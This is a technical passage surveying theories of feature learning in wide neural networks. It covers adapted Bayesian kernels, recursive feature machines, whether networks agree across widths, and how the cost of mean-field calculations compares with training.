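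Suppose there are nine training inputs with labels of +1 or −1, so the label vector has a squared length of 9. Half of the random networks have a kernel with eigenvalue 0.8 along the labels, and the other half have 1.2. A Gaussian process with eigenvalue μ in that direction gives the labels a probability proportional to e^(−9/(2μ))/√μ, so the labels are about 5.3 times as probable under the larger eigenvalue. Weighting the networks by this probability gives the larger eigenvalue 84% of the weight and raises the average from 1 to 1.14. In a network 100 times wider, the two eigenvalues would be 0.98 and 1.02, and the average would rise to only about 1.002.

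This matches Fischer and colleagues' conclusion that larger fluctuations before training allow the kernel to adapt more strongly to the data. It also means that adaptation disappears as a network with ordinary scaling becomes very wide. Lauditi and colleagues preserve adaptation at infinite width by multiplying the loss by a factor proportional to the width N, so that the influence of the labels grows as fast as the variation between kernels shrinks. They find the adapted kernel by solving an optimization problem that balances how well a kernel explains the labels against how unlikely it was before training. They then forecast the network's outputs by regression with the adapted kernel of the last hidden layer.

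For deep linear networks, they reduce the problem to one equation. With orthogonal inputs, labels of length 1, unit weight decay and almost no noise, the last of L hidden layers has a kernel of size c along the labels, where

c = (1 + γ₀²/c)^L

The expression for layer ℓ is the same, with ℓ as the exponent. With eight hidden layers and γ₀ = 4, c rises from 1 before training to about 30, but the first hidden layer's value is only about 1.5, so nearly all the alignment happens in the later layers. The kernels of a trained network about 1,000 units wide matched the theory at these settings.

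Their test on a deep nonlinear network used a five-layer ReLU network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It wasn't a forecast, because the solver started from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The solver returned to those kernels, which shows that they are a stable solution of the theory, but not that the solver would have found them without the trained network.

Some Bayesian theories reach a different conclusion about the outputs in the proportional regime, where the width and the number of training examples grow together. According to Lauditi and colleagues, several of these papers claim that the average prediction is the same as the lazy kernel's and that only its variance changes. This can happen if the labels only rescale the kernel, because rescaling doesn't change its regression forecast. Lauditi and colleagues found that the lazy kernel described their networks poorly,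 but they used a different scaling, so the results don't necessarily conflict. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues the work on the proportional regime. A forecaster has to decide which regime a finite network is closer to before choosing a theory.

### Recursive feature machines

Another approach adapts a kernel to the labels without describing a network's hidden units at all. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, propose that fully connected networks learn by gradually reweighting features in proportion to their influence on the predictions. A recursive feature machine does this with kernel regression. In a simple version with one weight per input coordinate, the steps are:

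1. Fit a kernel regression in which the kernel depends on the distance between two inputs.
2. Measure the slope of the fitted function along each coordinate at every training input, and average the squared slopes.
3. Recompute the distances, multiplying the squared difference along each coordinate by its average squared slope.
4. Fit the regression again with the new distances, and repeat.

The full method averages the product of the slopes along each pair of input coordinates, so it can also emphasize directions that combine several coordinates. The tangent kernel instead uses gradients with respect to the weights.

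Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates with equal variance, and only the first determines the label. If the first fit has an average squared slope of 0.64 along that coordinate and 0.0025 along each of the others, reweighting raises the first coordinate's share of the squared distance between inputs from 1% to 72%. In the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues, this lowers the effective dimension from 100 to 1. The next regression therefore needs far fewer examples to learn a complicated function of the first coordinate.

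Lauditi and colleagues say such algorithms are more accurate than the initial kernel and can also reproduce grokking. But good accuracy doesn't show that a trained network has learned the same function. The algorithm also has no setting for γ₀ or the size of the starting weights. Given the same images and labels, it returns the same kernel whether the network is lazy or rich, so it can't forecast both.

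Reweighting the inputs also cannot reproduce some changes in a network's kernel. Suppose the label depends only on an input's distance from the origin, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The average squared slope is then the same in every direction, so the algorithm doesn't change the relative distances between inputs, but a trained network's kernel can still align with the labels.

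The method also depends on how much of the target the first regression recovers. For a cubic target in 100 dimensions, regression on 1,000 examples misses almost all of the target, so the first set of slopes is probably mostly noise.

### Do networks of different widths agree?

A theory of infinitely wide networks is useful in practice only if finite networks come close to the limit. Mean-field theory predicts that sufficiently wide networks with the same γ₀ train in nearly the same way. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this by training convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on two CIFAR-10 classes. With four hidden layers, test loss, test error and the last layer's alignment with the labels followed similar curves at both widths. With six hidden layers, the losses and predictions still agreed, but the kernels of the deeper layers differed more. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent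 Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) makes the broader claim in its title.

Agreement between networks with 250 and 500 channels doesn't prove that either is close to the infinite limit. Lauditi and colleagues state that random fluctuations around the limit shrink as 1/√N. If a systematic gap from the limit shrank at the same rate, doubling the width would remove only 29% of it. The gap left at 500 channels would then be 2.4 times the difference between the two networks.

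Comparing networks directly with the theory is a better test. Lauditi and colleagues did this at several widths and found the effects of finite width negligible under feature-learning scaling. But they warn that the eigenvalues of a network's kernel differ noticeably from those in the infinite-width limit when its width is comparable to the number of training examples. The theory assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows, and Bordelon and Pehlevan say it may break down otherwise. Most practical networks have many more training examples than units per layer, so success on a few hundred images is weak evidence that the theory works for them.

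If networks of different widths do agree, a forecaster may not need the theory, because a narrow network trained with the same γ₀ can forecast a wide network's outputs before the wide one is trained. The compute per training step of a fully connected network grows roughly as the square of its width, so a network a tenth as wide needs about 1% of the compute per step.

### When the theory costs more than training

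Training a network with N units per layer on n examples for T time steps takes on the order of nN²T operations. The full mean-field calculation for a deep network takes about n³T³, because it multiplies matrices with nT rows. The two counts are equal when N = nT, so the theory requires less computation than training only when the network is much wider than nT.

With 10 images and 100 time steps, the theory and training take the same amount of computation at a width of 1,000. With 1,000 images and 1,000 time steps, they take the same amount at a width of a million. At a width of 1,000, the theory would then take about a million times as much computation as training, ignoring constant factors. Each table of kernel values would have 10¹² entries.

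| Method | What it needs besides inputs and labels | Computing time | Largest test against networks | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | Architecture, γ₀, weight decay, length of training | About n³T³ for deep networks | 10 images (three hidden layers); 1,000 images (two-layer convolutional network) | Kernel and outputs throughout training |
| Leading correction to the lazy kernel | Architecture, γ₀, length of training | About n⁴T | 100 inputs (five-layer linear network) | Small changes in the kernel |
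| Adapted Bayesian kernel | Architecture, γ₀, weight decay, noise level | Repeated sampling with n × n tables, but no time steps | Two CIFAR-10 classes (two-layer network) | Average output after long, noisy training |

The table leaves out the five-layer Bayesian test because that test began with the trained network's kernels. Recursive feature machines need only the data and a starting kernel, but their result isn't a forecast for any particular network. Each round solves one kernel regression, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n training examples with a direct method.

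Lavie and colleagues note that results linking a kernel's eigenvalues to what it learns also matter in the rich regime, with the adapted kernel in place of the fixed one. But the adapted kernel depends on the training set, so forecasting a scaling exponent requires solving the theory again for each training set size. For a deep network, the mean-field calculation takes about eight times as much computation when the number of examples doubles.

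To reach larger datasets, Bordelon and Pehlevan point to earlier work that made the infinite-width calculation feasible on all of CIFAR-10 by projecting gradient descent's updates. The forecast applies to networks trained with these modified updates, so someone would still have to check how closely ordinary training matches the modified version.
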